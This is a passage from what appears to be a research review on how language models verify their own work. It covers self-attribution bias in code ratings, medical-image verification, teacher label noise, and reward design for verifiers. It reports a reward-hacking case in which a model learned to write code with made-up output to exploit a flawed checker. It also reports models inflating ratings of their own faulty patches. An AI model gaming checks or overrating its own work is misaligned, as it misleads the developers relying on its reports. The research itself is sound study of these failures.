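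The blind spot fell by 76%, but that figure slightly overstates the benefit of the training. On the word problems, the gap narrowed partly because the model became worse at correcting the user's errors (from 65.2% to 55.6%).

Tsui also examined two models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. These shifted in a consistent direction depending on whether the error was in the user's text or the model's own. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards the "user's text" side raised its correction rate on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random push of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

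### How much of the problem this explains for natural errors

The 64.5% applies to errors that Tsui inserted, most of which the models could easily recognize. Tsui also collected natural errors from three small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) and showed each model its own errors in a user message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. One of the two sources included olympiad-level problems, and leaving them out raised that source's figures only to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

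These rates are a lower bound on what the models could detect, since a model that noticed its mistake but failed to repair it got no credit. Even so, the contrast with inserted mistakes is large. Two of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, corrected 65% and 90% of the mistakes inserted in word problems when these appeared in the user's text. Models tend to make natural errors where they are weak, and moving an error to another part of the conversation doesn't remove the weakness.

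Song's experiment suggests the same, since a fresh session did not clearly beat a single review in the original one. However, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes that the fresh reviewer also couldn't see the original request. This may have made some errors harder to find and hidden a benefit of starting fresh.

### Ratings of code before and after a change of turn

A fresh conversation made much more difference in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), where models rated their own code. The models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. SWE-bench's automatic tests determined which patches were correct. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common.

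They varied where the patch appeared when the model rated it. In the baseline, the patch was in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "same turn" version, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. In the "previous turn" version, the patch was the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

Khullar and colleagues evaluated the ratings using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike the detection rate, AUROC doesn't depend on the rating a patch needs to be accepted.

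AUROC fell from 0.99 in the baseline to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same turn and to 0.92 when it rated the patch in the next turn. Given one passing and one failing patch, the model rated the failing one higher about 1 time in 100 in the baseline and about 11 times in 100 in the same turn. Ratings rose mostly for patches that failed, so a system that accepts every patch above a fixed rating would accept more bad code, even if the developer had chosen the threshold using ratings from fresh conversations.

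The models could recognize nearly all of these natural errors in a new conversation, so most of the misses here came from not checking for errors. However, an AUROC of 0.99 is unusually high, and the researchers describe their datasets and prompts as simple. Starting a new conversation might help less with harder patches.

When the patches came from another model, AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. In the plotted comparison, GPT-5 rates its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's, so the rater changes as well as whether the rater wrote the patches. Khullar and colleagues also compared many pairs of models, which avoids this problem, and again found the strongest bias where a model rated its own work. A developer who tests a verifier only on stored examples from other models could miss the bias.

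The model's risk ratings depended on whether the patch appeared in the conversation as something it had just produced, and much less on who was said to have written it. When the researchers presented insecure patches in new conversations as the model's own, as another model's or without an author, average ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale. Telling a model to review its code "as if someone else wrote it" is therefore unlikely to help much if the code is still in its previous reply.

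Telling a model that it wrote something can affect its judgment in other tasks. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. The seven models abandoned their correct answer in 48.7% of cases on average. When the researchers also told each model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, the average rose by 7.1 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which already abandoned its answer 97% of the time, to 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. The experiment measures persuasion more than verification, but it is a reason not to tell a verifier that the work is its own.

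### Medical images: errors that survive a fresh start

*Verification Mirage* shows that models can miss their own errors even in a fresh conversation. Six open models that accept both text and images answered questions about medical images from five datasets. The researchers then showed each answer, unchanged, to the same model in a new conversation, along with the image and the question, without revealing who had written it. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The paper's other figures imply that they accepted about 81% of their correct ones, so a verdict of "correct" was very weak evidence that an answer was right.

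A lenient verifier accepts many wrong answers from any model, so this figure alone doesn't show that a model has particular trouble with its own. The researchers therefore had all six models judge every wrong answer from all six, with the same instructions and without being told which model wrote it, giving 122,364 verdicts. They then fitted a statistical model that accounted for how lenient each verifier was overall and how convincing each model's errors were. This isolated the extra tendency of models to accept their own errors, which the paper expresses as an odds ratio.

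The odds of acceptance are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. If a verifier accepts half of another model's errors, the odds are 1. With the lowest odds ratio in the study, 2.32, it would accept 70% of its own errors, and with the highest, 8.53, it would accept 90%.

| Model | Own wrong answers accepted | Odds ratio, own errors against others' | Own wrong answers accepted with MirageCheck |
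|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5% | 3.17 | 29.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.9% | 5.38 | 55.3% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46.4% | 2.37 | 37.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77.4% | 8.53 | 51.8% |
| Lingshu-7B | 66.8% | 2.32 | 27.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 91.9% | 4.36 | 67.0% |

(The last column refers to the researchers' remedy, described below.)

The text's position in the conversation can't explain these ratios, because every answer was presented in the same way. But the models might favour answers in their own style, whether right or wrong. To test this, the researchers assembled equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The models favoured their own answers in both groups, but on average the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers. The difference was 26 points for Gemma-4-E4B, close to zero for two models and negative for Phi-4-Multimodal. Style may account for part of the effect,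 and the researchers say their comparison does not identify the mechanism.

When the models answered the question again without seeing the first answer, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it, and only about 8% were correct. This is stronger evidence that the models lacked the knowledge, because hiding the first answer should have helped if it had merely swayed them. The 8% is close to the 4 to 11% that Tsui found for natural errors by small models, but the tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much.

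Directing the models to the relevant part of the image didn't reliably help either. The researchers used bounding boxes from one dataset to mark that region or crop the image to it. Marking it lowered acceptance of wrong and correct answers by similar amounts. Cropping lowered acceptance of correct answers more than acceptance of wrong ones, though the uncertainty is wide because there were only 194 cases. The models could still miss an error when given the right region.

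Supplying missing knowledge improved the verifiers' verdicts but still left many failures. The researchers tested this with simple questions, such as whether the centre of a marked box lay in the left or right half of an image. Verifiers gave a correct, readable verdict in 48.3% of cases with no extra information, 44.3% when told the box's vertical position, which is irrelevant to a left-or-right question, and 57.3% when told its horizontal position. The horizontal position all but gives away the answer, yet verifiers given it still failed in more than four cases out of ten. Some of these failures were unreadable outputs, but even among the readable verdicts only 60.4% were correct. These models had trouble using a fact as well as obtaining it, and a label can't be assumed to fix that.

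### MirageCheck and the value of a narrower question

The researchers' remedy, MirageCheck, uses the same model without further training. It re-examines only the answers that the model has already accepted. Suppose that a model has called a white area on a chest X-ray pneumonia. It first answers the question again without seeing that answer and, say, suggests fluid around the lung. The method then has three stages, each in a separate context:

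1. **Contrast.** The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart. It might ask whether the white area has a smooth, curved upper edge, as fluid often does.
2. **Measure.** The model sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. **Bind.** The model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first, and chooses the one that the observation supports. The original answer remains accepted only if the model chooses it.

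The second answer is only a hint about what to look for. It doesn't count as a vote, because a model that solves a problem twice often makes the same mistake both times.

Averaged over the six models, MirageCheck lowered false acceptance from 71.0% to 44.8%. Judging by the paper's figures, it also lowered acceptance of correct answers, from about 81% to 65%. The gap between acceptance of correct and incorrect answers therefore roughly doubled, from 10 to 20 points. That is a real improvement, but the verifier is still weak. MirageCheck's false acceptance rate was lower than the best competing method's by 14.6 points when averaged by model and 19.4 points when averaged by dataset. The two averages should agree, and the paper doesn't explain why they don't.

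MirageCheck's gain came partly from which acceptances it withdrew, not just how many. On one dataset, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected) started at 56.4%. It fell to 55.3% when the researchers withdrew the same number of acceptances at random, rose to 58.2% when they withdrew acceptance whenever a second attempt disagreed with the first, and reached 64.2% with MirageCheck. MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer. In a separate comparison, using nine calls for a majority vote of ordinary verdicts left false acceptance at 76%, against 56% for MirageCheck, although fewer than half of the cases had usable verdicts from every method.

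MirageCheck makes it harder to tell whether a model missed an error because it didn't look or because it lacked the knowledge. The model receives no new facts, yet it rejects some errors that it had accepted in a fresh conversation with the answer's author hidden. In those cases, it must have been able to detect the relevant feature but hadn't used it to judge the answer, because the general question "is this answer correct?" had led it to repeat its first judgment. So a model that still accepts an error in a fresh conversation may have the knowledge to reject it, and someone has to try a more specific question before concluding that it doesn't.

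### When the verdict becomes feedback

The researchers also ran a five-turn loop in which a verifier judged the current answer and passed its verdict and explanation back to the solver. With ordinary verification, depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the verifier accepted them. The solver corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers. Average accuracy over all questions fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

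As the verifier, MirageCheck accepted a wrong answer at least once in 42.7% of initially wrong cases, down from 87.7% without it. Final accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start. Better verdicts kept the loop from doing harm but led to few corrections, as one would expect if the solver still couldn't find the right answer once it knew its first was wrong. MedGemma was an exception to the general improvement, with more false acceptances on three of the five datasets.

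### Verifiers from the same and other model families

If models miss errors because of gaps in what they know, a verifier with different gaps should do better. Lu and colleagues tested this on nine sets of problems, from sudoku to questions about social science. Their main comparison used 21 models from four families, each a series of related models from one developer. Every model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families. The remaining models had not gone through the later stages of training, and the researchers used them to measure the effect of those stages.

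Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from other model families. Models that solved problems more accurately were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Checking their own solutions added almost nothing for the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

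These comparisons are less controlled than those in the medical study. When a strong model judges other families, it mostly judges weaker solvers, whose errors may be easier to spot and whose lower accuracy leaves more room for improvement. This could explain some of the advantage across families.

Comparing the solutions themselves gives more direct evidence. Lu and colleagues used a separate model to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, then compared the solver's lists with the verifier's. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers whose own solutions were more similar to the solver's accepted more wrong solutions and had lower verifier gain. False acceptance also rose with similarity within families. A developer choosing a second model as a verifier should therefore check how similar its solutions are to the solver's, as well as how accurate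 it is. The comparison doesn't show whether verifiers accept wrong solutions because the reasoning looks familiar or because they share the gaps that led to the solver's errors.

Another explanation, from Lu and colleagues, is that strong models judge their own work poorly because they have already checked it. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The model would then have removed the errors it could see before giving its verdict. The phrases are a crude measure, since Kang and colleagues found that most such checks change nothing. But the explanation doesn't require every check to work, only that the remaining errors be harder for that model to detect than the ones it removed.

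The reasoning models Tsui tested fit this account. They corrected errors in their own text about as often as errors in the user's, and sometimes more often. Failing to look for errors may therefore be a smaller part of the problem for current reasoning models than for the chat models in which researchers first measured it. But it hasn't disappeared. Khullar and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce its bias when it judged the risks of its own code.

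### What this predicts about training on labels

If a model can recognize errors but doesn't look for them in its own work, labels should fix the problem fairly easily. A label of "incorrect" only has to teach the model to use an ability it already has. A few thousand examples might be enough, and the habit of checking should carry over to other subjects, as it did when Tsui trained a model mostly on non-mathematical samples and tested it on mathematics.

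Labels should be much less effective at supplying missing knowledge. Telling a model that "pneumonia" is wrong for one X-ray rules out one answer for that image but doesn't teach it that a curved upper edge suggests fluid. The model might learn this from many labelled images that share the feature, or it might learn only that "pneumonia" is often wrong in the training set. A written critique that names the feature gives the model more to learn from, if the critique is right and the model can recognize the feature in a new image.

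A developer can test this prediction by sorting the model's natural errors before training. One group contains errors that the model accepts in the original conversation but rejects in a fresh one. Another contains errors that it also accepts in a fresh conversation, repeats when solving the problem again, and still misses after a more specific question. Each test needs several runs, because a single verdict may change by chance. If the prediction is right, training on labels will quickly raise the detection rate for the first group, including errors in subjects absent from the training data. The rate for the second group should rise slowly, and mostly on problems close to the training examples.

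## Choosing the teacher and checking its labels

Labels can help a model catch its errors only if they mark those errors as wrong. A developer can get labels from an answer key, human experts, a stronger model, the solver when shown the correct answer, or repeated attempts to finish a solution from a given step. Labels from these teachers can differ for the same text, such as the version of the pencil solution that reaches the right answer, 93, through two wrong steps.

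### Where the labels come from

An answer key is the teacher that takes the least work to use. A program compares a solution's final answer with the stored one, so the pencil solution is labeled "correct" because 93 matches. But a solution can reach the correct answer despite a wrong step. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics check solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the harder MATH problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of mostly olympiad-level problems. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a model that finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 but still gets the correct final answer, because the question asks only for |x|.

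Many of these wrong steps don't affect the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) examined solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a wrong step, but the argument for the answer failed in only two. In the other 22, the model had repaired the mistake, or the mistake concerned a side point or a number that didn't affect the result. Labels from an answer key may therefore be good enough to train a verifier of final answers, but they may teach a verifier of steps to pass wrong ones.

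Checking against an answer key also rejects some correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that differed from the stored answer only in how they were written. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. The stored answer itself is sometimes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues judged it incorrect or physically unsound for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

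Human experts can mark the bad subtraction in the pencil solution, but their labels are expensive and the experts often disagree. Zheng and colleagues assigned three experts to each solution and, when needed, brought in up to two more until three agreed. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions, even though the experts could consult a reference solution. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the first wrong step. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test set covering logic and science, annotators read and answered one another's objections, but about 15% of the items were still dropped. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a widely used collection of some 800,000 human step labels.

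A stronger model can label solutions without an answer key, but it may lack the knowledge to judge them. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models whether the physics solutions contained an error. The models' balanced accuracy averaged 63.7%, where chance is 50%. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and 4% of the sound ones. Labels from such a teacher also get worse as the solver improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier's rejection rate for wrong solutions fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them became stronger.

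### A teacher that has the answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether showing a model the correct answer makes it a better teacher. They gave the eight models the reference answer and told them that it was correct, but that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Average balanced accuracy rose to 79.6%. Nearly all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where detection rose by 30 percentage points. Detection fell by 8 points for solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, but there were only 24 of these, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. A rule that rejected every solution whose answer differed from the reference would have scored 88.8%, better than the models' average.

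With the reference, the models named the exact first wrong step in 38% of faulty solutions, up from 26% without it. But they also named a later step more often, in 35% of faulty solutions compared with 21%, perhaps because they worked backwards from the wrong answer. A teacher given the reference would rightly mark the original pencil solution, which ended in 103, as incorrect, but might place the error at the addition in step 3.

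Giving a model a wrong reference answer harms its checking more than giving it none. In a second experiment with seven of the models, the researchers left each faulty solution unchanged but presented its wrong final answer as the reference. The models flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than with the true reference, and 39 points fewer than with no reference. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had located the first error exactly without a reference, it now passed the solution. The researchers also paired 50 sound solutions with a wrong reference, which raised the share flagged by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model marked a correct intermediate step as wrong. A wrong reference can therefore lead a teacher to write a specific and convincing critique of a mistake that doesn't exist, which matters for the training on written critiques described later.

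These were mostly models judging other models' work, and they had only the final answer. A solver shown a full worked solution might locate its own errors better, though it might also compare answers instead of checking steps.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Developers who want step labels without paying experts often estimate them by sampling. A model continues the solution several times from each step, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct answer. The step's "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and its "hard" label is "correct" if at least one does.

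Suppose that eight continuations start after 168 − 95 = 83. If one of them rechecks the subtraction and ends at 93, the hard label for the bad step is "correct". *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the general formula. If each of N continuations reaches the right answer with probability r, then

chance of a "correct" label = 1 − (1 − r)^N

With r = 0.1 and N = 8, a wrong step gets the label "correct" 57% of the time. With r = 0.05, a correct step that leaves a hard problem to solve gets the label "incorrect" 66% of the time. The labels measure how easily a particular model can solve the problem from that point, which is only loosely related to whether the step is right.

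Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K and found agreement of 61% to 67%, depending on which of seven Qwen models they used. Larger models did no better, possibly because a model that is good at recovering from mistakes makes more wrong steps look right. They then had another model identify continuations that succeeded by correcting the step being labelled, and counted those as failures, which raised agreement to between 67% and 71%. Some of the human labels are also wrong, so even a perfect method would not reach 100%.

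### Random mistakes and systematic ones

The share of false labels is a poor guide to what a student will learn from them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a teacher's mistakes random if the chance of mislabeling a solution depends only on whether the solution is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the problem or on other features of the solution.

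Suppose a training set contains 1,000 wrong solutions, 200 of which have a unit conversion error, and the teacher labels 200 of the 1,000 "correct". If the teacher's mistakes are random, it labels about 40 of the unit errors "correct" and 160 "incorrect". A student that learns the more common label for each kind of error will reject all the wrong solutions, and its detection rate can reach 100%. If the teacher instead misses every unit error and nothing else, the student learns to accept unit errors. Its detection rate is then 80%, and more labels from the same teacher won't raise it.

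The student can average out the teacher's random mistakes only if it sees enough examples that it can recognise as the same kind. With only three examples of some error, a teacher that is wrong 20% of the time mislabels at least two of them about one time in ten.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward, shows the same difference. Suppose the teacher accepts a share c of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, and its mistakes are random. A correct answer earns c on average and a wrong one earns f, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to c − f. As long as c is greater than f, training still favors correct answers, but more weakly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after the experimenters reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared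 with 75.9% with correct rewards. But even random noise is not always safe, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30%.

Systematic false acceptances can be far worse. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that was accurate except that it accepted any answer containing the word "python". One model learned to write code with made-up output, and its accuracy ended near zero, although the checker made few mistakes at the start. A verifier trained on a fixed set of labelled solutions doesn't write the solutions, so it can't learn to write ones that trigger its teacher's errors. But it can still learn the teacher's false rule and apply it to new solutions.

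### What noisy step labels do to a verifier

*ProcessBench* tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step, if there is one, in each of 3,400 mathematics solutions. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. This mean is low if either accuracy is low, so a verifier that passes every solution scores 0.

The table shows average scores for verifiers with about 7 billion parameters, all built on Qwen2.5-Math. The last four rows come from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), and the row on final answers comes from *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The other rows come from Xie and colleagues.

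| Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 30.4 |
| Sampled continuations, with self-corrections counted as failures | 44.3 |
| The same, with doubtful labels then revised | 57.4 |
| Final answers only | 40.2 |
| Human step labels | 58.5 |
| Human step labels, with a stronger model classifying the errors | 65.2 |
| The same, plus sampled labels that the stronger model confirmed | 69.5 |
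| A much larger set of sampled labels, filtered for reliability | 73.5 |

The rows differ in training method and amount of data as well as in labels. The first two give the cleanest comparison because Xie and colleagues changed only how they labelled the sampled continuations. The verifier located the first error in 12.6% of the faulty solutions to OlympiadBench problems when trained on the original labels, and in 22.5% when trained on the corrected ones. The high score in the last row shows that sampled labels can work well after heavy filtering.

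The third row needs more caution. After a first round of training, Xie and colleagues had the verifier rescore every step, replaced each label that differed greatly from the verifier's score with that score, and trained again. This removes labelling mistakes that the verifier can recognise. But a large disagreement may also mean that the teacher has caught an error the verifier confidently accepts, and revising that label would discard what the verifier needed to learn. The score doesn't show how often this happened.

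Jia and colleagues train a verifier without sampling continuations. It scores every step, combines the scores with the most weight on the most suspicious steps, and learns from whether the final answer was right. It scored 40.2, compared with 27.8 for a verifier trained on hard labels from sampled continuations, using the same training solutions and starting model. Errors in the answer key still affect the training, and they say the method still performs worse than training on human step labels.

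A model can get somewhat better at finding reasoning errors without outside labels. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) had a model judge several solutions together by estimating the probability of a plus or minus sign after each step. They then trained a copy of the model to find the error positions that these probabilities favoured. The copy located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the original did when judging each solution separately. Since the teacher and student are the same model, the training probably makes better use of what the model already knows rather than adding knowledge.

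All of these scores are for solutions written by a fixed set of older Qwen and Llama models, so they don't measure how well a verifier detects its own errors.

### What 814 training runs passed on

A better teacher is worth its cost only if the student can apply some of the teacher's knowledge to problems outside the training set. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied this in 814 reinforcement learning runs. The students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only if the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. Each run trained the student on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

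The graders included the answer key, five open models of about the students' size, and a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The open models judged answers without seeing the reference and gave a probability that each was correct. The researchers also tested one of the open models with access to the reference, as well as graders whose verdicts they set by hand.

At the usual threshold of 50%, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that students hardly learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold to reach one of three acceptance rates on the untrained student's answers: the same rate as the answer key, 50%, or 35%. The 35% setting forces a judge to reject correct answers. If 83% of a student's answers are right, the judge must reject at least 58% of the right ones, however accurate it is. The table shows results for Llama with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge on PopQA, a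 set of questions about well-known people, places and works.

| Strictness | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | New questions the student declined | Known capitals of former states declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold | 13% | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Accepts as many as the key | 26% | 18% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepts 50% | 42% | 6% | 48% | 88% |
| Accepts 35% | 56% | 2% | 61% | 98% |

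**Single answers.** Students learned little of what the teachers knew about individual answers. For comparison, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained student and had it abstain on the questions where the fewest samples agreed. It abstained on the same share of questions as the trained student. On a 100-point scale, students trained with the key scored 0.8 points below this rule, those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those trained with the judge that saw the reference scored 1.0 above it. The last two differences could be due to chance.

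The students corrected some wrong answers but also made some correct ones wrong. Any training causes some of these changes, so the researchers subtracted the changes in students that had learned only from their own majority vote. That left a gain of 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, or about one corrected answer per hundred questions. Mistaken approval of single answers didn't carry over much to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

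**Kinds of question.** Llama did learn to decline a whole category of questions when the judge rejected most of its answers in that category. The last column of the table covers the capitals of former countries, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Llama could name 187 of these capitals before training, and none of the 187 appeared in the training set. The training set had 17 other questions of this kind, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly. At the strictest setting, the judge rejected 11 of those 12 correct answers, and Llama then declined 98% of the 187 questions. It still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day countries.

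To show that the 12 verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of its verdicts and changed only those 12. They took the list from the setting where the judge accepted as many answers as the key did. Llama declined 5% of the known former-state capitals when all 12 verdicts were set to "accept", and 90% when all 12 were set to "reject". Llama hadn't forgotten the answers. After it was trained with strict judges, the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", and it gave the right capital for 95% of those it had declined.

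The student also exaggerated a difference in its teacher's verdicts. At the strictest setting, the teacher, OLMo-2, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The student declined 89% and 5%, respectively. It had apparently learned a general rule about former states from verdicts that differed only in degree.

A majority vote of five judges was more accurate overall than the individual judges, but this jury did not help as a teacher because the judges shared many of their mistakes. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer at the strictest setting, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. At the same strictness, the jury rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the students trained on its verdicts declined 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had known. Larger models share mistakes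 too. Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Strict judges changed which questions their students declined without increasing the total. Per 100 new questions, their students declined to give 25.5 answers they knew. The figure was 26.6 for students trained with an answer key that also rejected correct answers at random, at the same overall rate of abstention. In the experiment with the 12 verdicts, Llama abstained on 8% of new questions when the list accepted all 12 and on 6% when it rejected them. A developer watching only accuracy and abstention would have had little reason to suspect that the student had stopped answering most questions in a category.

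### How far the result applies to verifiers

Saying "I don't know" is a judgement on one's own answer, so these students were learning something close to self-verification. The result suggests that a verifier will more easily learn which kinds of solution its teacher tends to reject than what makes a particular solution wrong.

But a student can check a calculation by doing it a second way, which it can't do with the name of a capital city, so labels on reasoning might teach a way of checking that works on new problems. One exception in the study makes this more plausible. Training with a judge that favoured full sentences taught Llama to write them on new questions, and it then correctly answered about a third of those it had previously got wrong. A habit that applies to every question can evidently carry over to new ones, even when knowledge of individual answers doesn't.

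The study is also mainly about false rejections, while a verifier's most serious fault is false acceptance. There is some evidence that leniency also carries over from judge to student. In 18 of 20 comparisons between judges on one dataset, students were more willing to answer new questions where only their own judge would have accepted the wrong answer. The students were small, and a penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Yue and Vance did not establish whether the effect occurs in longer, open-ended answers.

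Their recommendation to replace the judge with the student's own vote suits verification less well. Rewarding the answer given in at least 20 of 32 samples taught abstention about as well as the answer key did, and students kept about nine in ten of the capitals. But when a solver makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the vote labels that mistake "correct", so a verifier needs a teacher that marks those answers wrong.

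### Auditing a teacher before use

A developer should compare the teacher's verdicts with verdicts known to be correct on the student's own wrong solutions, separately for each kind of problem and at the strictness planned for training. The teacher's average accuracy on a public benchmark can't rule out any of the faults described above.

1. **Collect the student's natural errors.** Run the solver on problems whose answers someone has confirmed, and keep both wrong and correct solutions. If the verifier is to judge steps, have experts check some solutions with correct answers as well. Errors from a weaker model would make the teacher look better than it is.
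2. **Run the teacher exactly as in training.** Use the same instructions, the same access to a reference and the same threshold. The judge in the table above rejected 13% of correct answers at its usual threshold and 56% at the strictest one, so an audit at the wrong setting would be badly misleading.
3. **Count both kinds of mistake by category.** For each kind of problem and error, record the share of wrong solutions the teacher accepts and the share of correct ones it rejects. If it accepts 10 of 50 unit errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, so small categories need more examples.
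4. **Test how far the teacher depends on the reference.** If it sees a reference answer, replace that answer with the student's own wrong one for some solutions. A teacher that then stops reporting the error has mostly been comparing answers. Its labels may still be usable for final answers, but experts should check its claims about where errors occur.

The categories have to be narrow. On PopQA, strict judges rejected few of the confident, correct answers about capitals overall, because most of those questions concerned familiar countries. The low overall rate hid how often they rejected such answers about former states. Yue and Vance found an easy way to look for this problem without an answer key, by counting how often the teacher rejects answers that the student gives in at least 31 of 32 attempts. This ranked categories in nearly the same order as a count that used the true answers.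 It can't reveal false acceptances, though, because it can't distinguish an error the student makes every time from a correct answer it gives every time.

If the audit finds a category in which the teacher is usually wrong, the developer can remove those examples or have experts relabel them. Relabelling may take little work, since in the experiment with capitals only 12 answers out of 750 questions needed it. Removing the examples leaves the student with its untrained judgement on that category, which is better than teaching it the teacher's mistake.

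## Training on right-or-wrong labels

The simplest way to use a teacher is to train the verifier on the teacher's verdicts alone, without explanations. For the pencil solution that ends in 103, the label is just "incorrect". Most experiments with this method take labels from an answer key. They test whether largely accurate labels can teach a model to judge its own work, but they don't show what it would learn from a fallible teacher.

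### The recipe and its reward

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used a version of the recipe with four steps, which they repeated 1,000 times:

1. **Sample.** The current model writes eight solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems.
2. **Label.** A program compares each final answer with the key and labels the solution correct or incorrect.
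3. **Filter and balance.** The researchers discard malformed and overlong solutions, along with every solution to a problem that the model got wrong all eight times. From the rest they pick 128 solutions to varied problems, half of them correct and half incorrect.
4. **Train.** The model reads a problem and one of these solutions, reasons about it and gives a verdict. Training makes verdicts that match the label more likely.

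The sampling has to continue during training because the model's errors change as it learns. Liu, Liang and colleagues report in *Trust, But Verify* (2025) that using fresh solutions was crucial to the success of their similar method, RISE.

With supervised fine-tuning, step 4 minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label. With reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward r that depends on its verdict v and the label y:

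r = 1 if v = y, and r = 0 if v ≠ y

Balancing matters because of what this reward pays for. If a share s of the training solutions is correct, and the verifier accepts a share c of the correct ones and f of the wrong ones, then

average reward = sc + (1 − s)(1 − f)

Suppose nine in ten solutions are correct. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones (c = 0.9, f = 0.4) gets an average reward of 0.87, while one that accepts everything gets 0.9, so training would favour the useless verifier. With equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, the average reward is ½ + (c − f)/2, which gives 0.75 for the useful verifier and 0.5 for the one that accepts everything.

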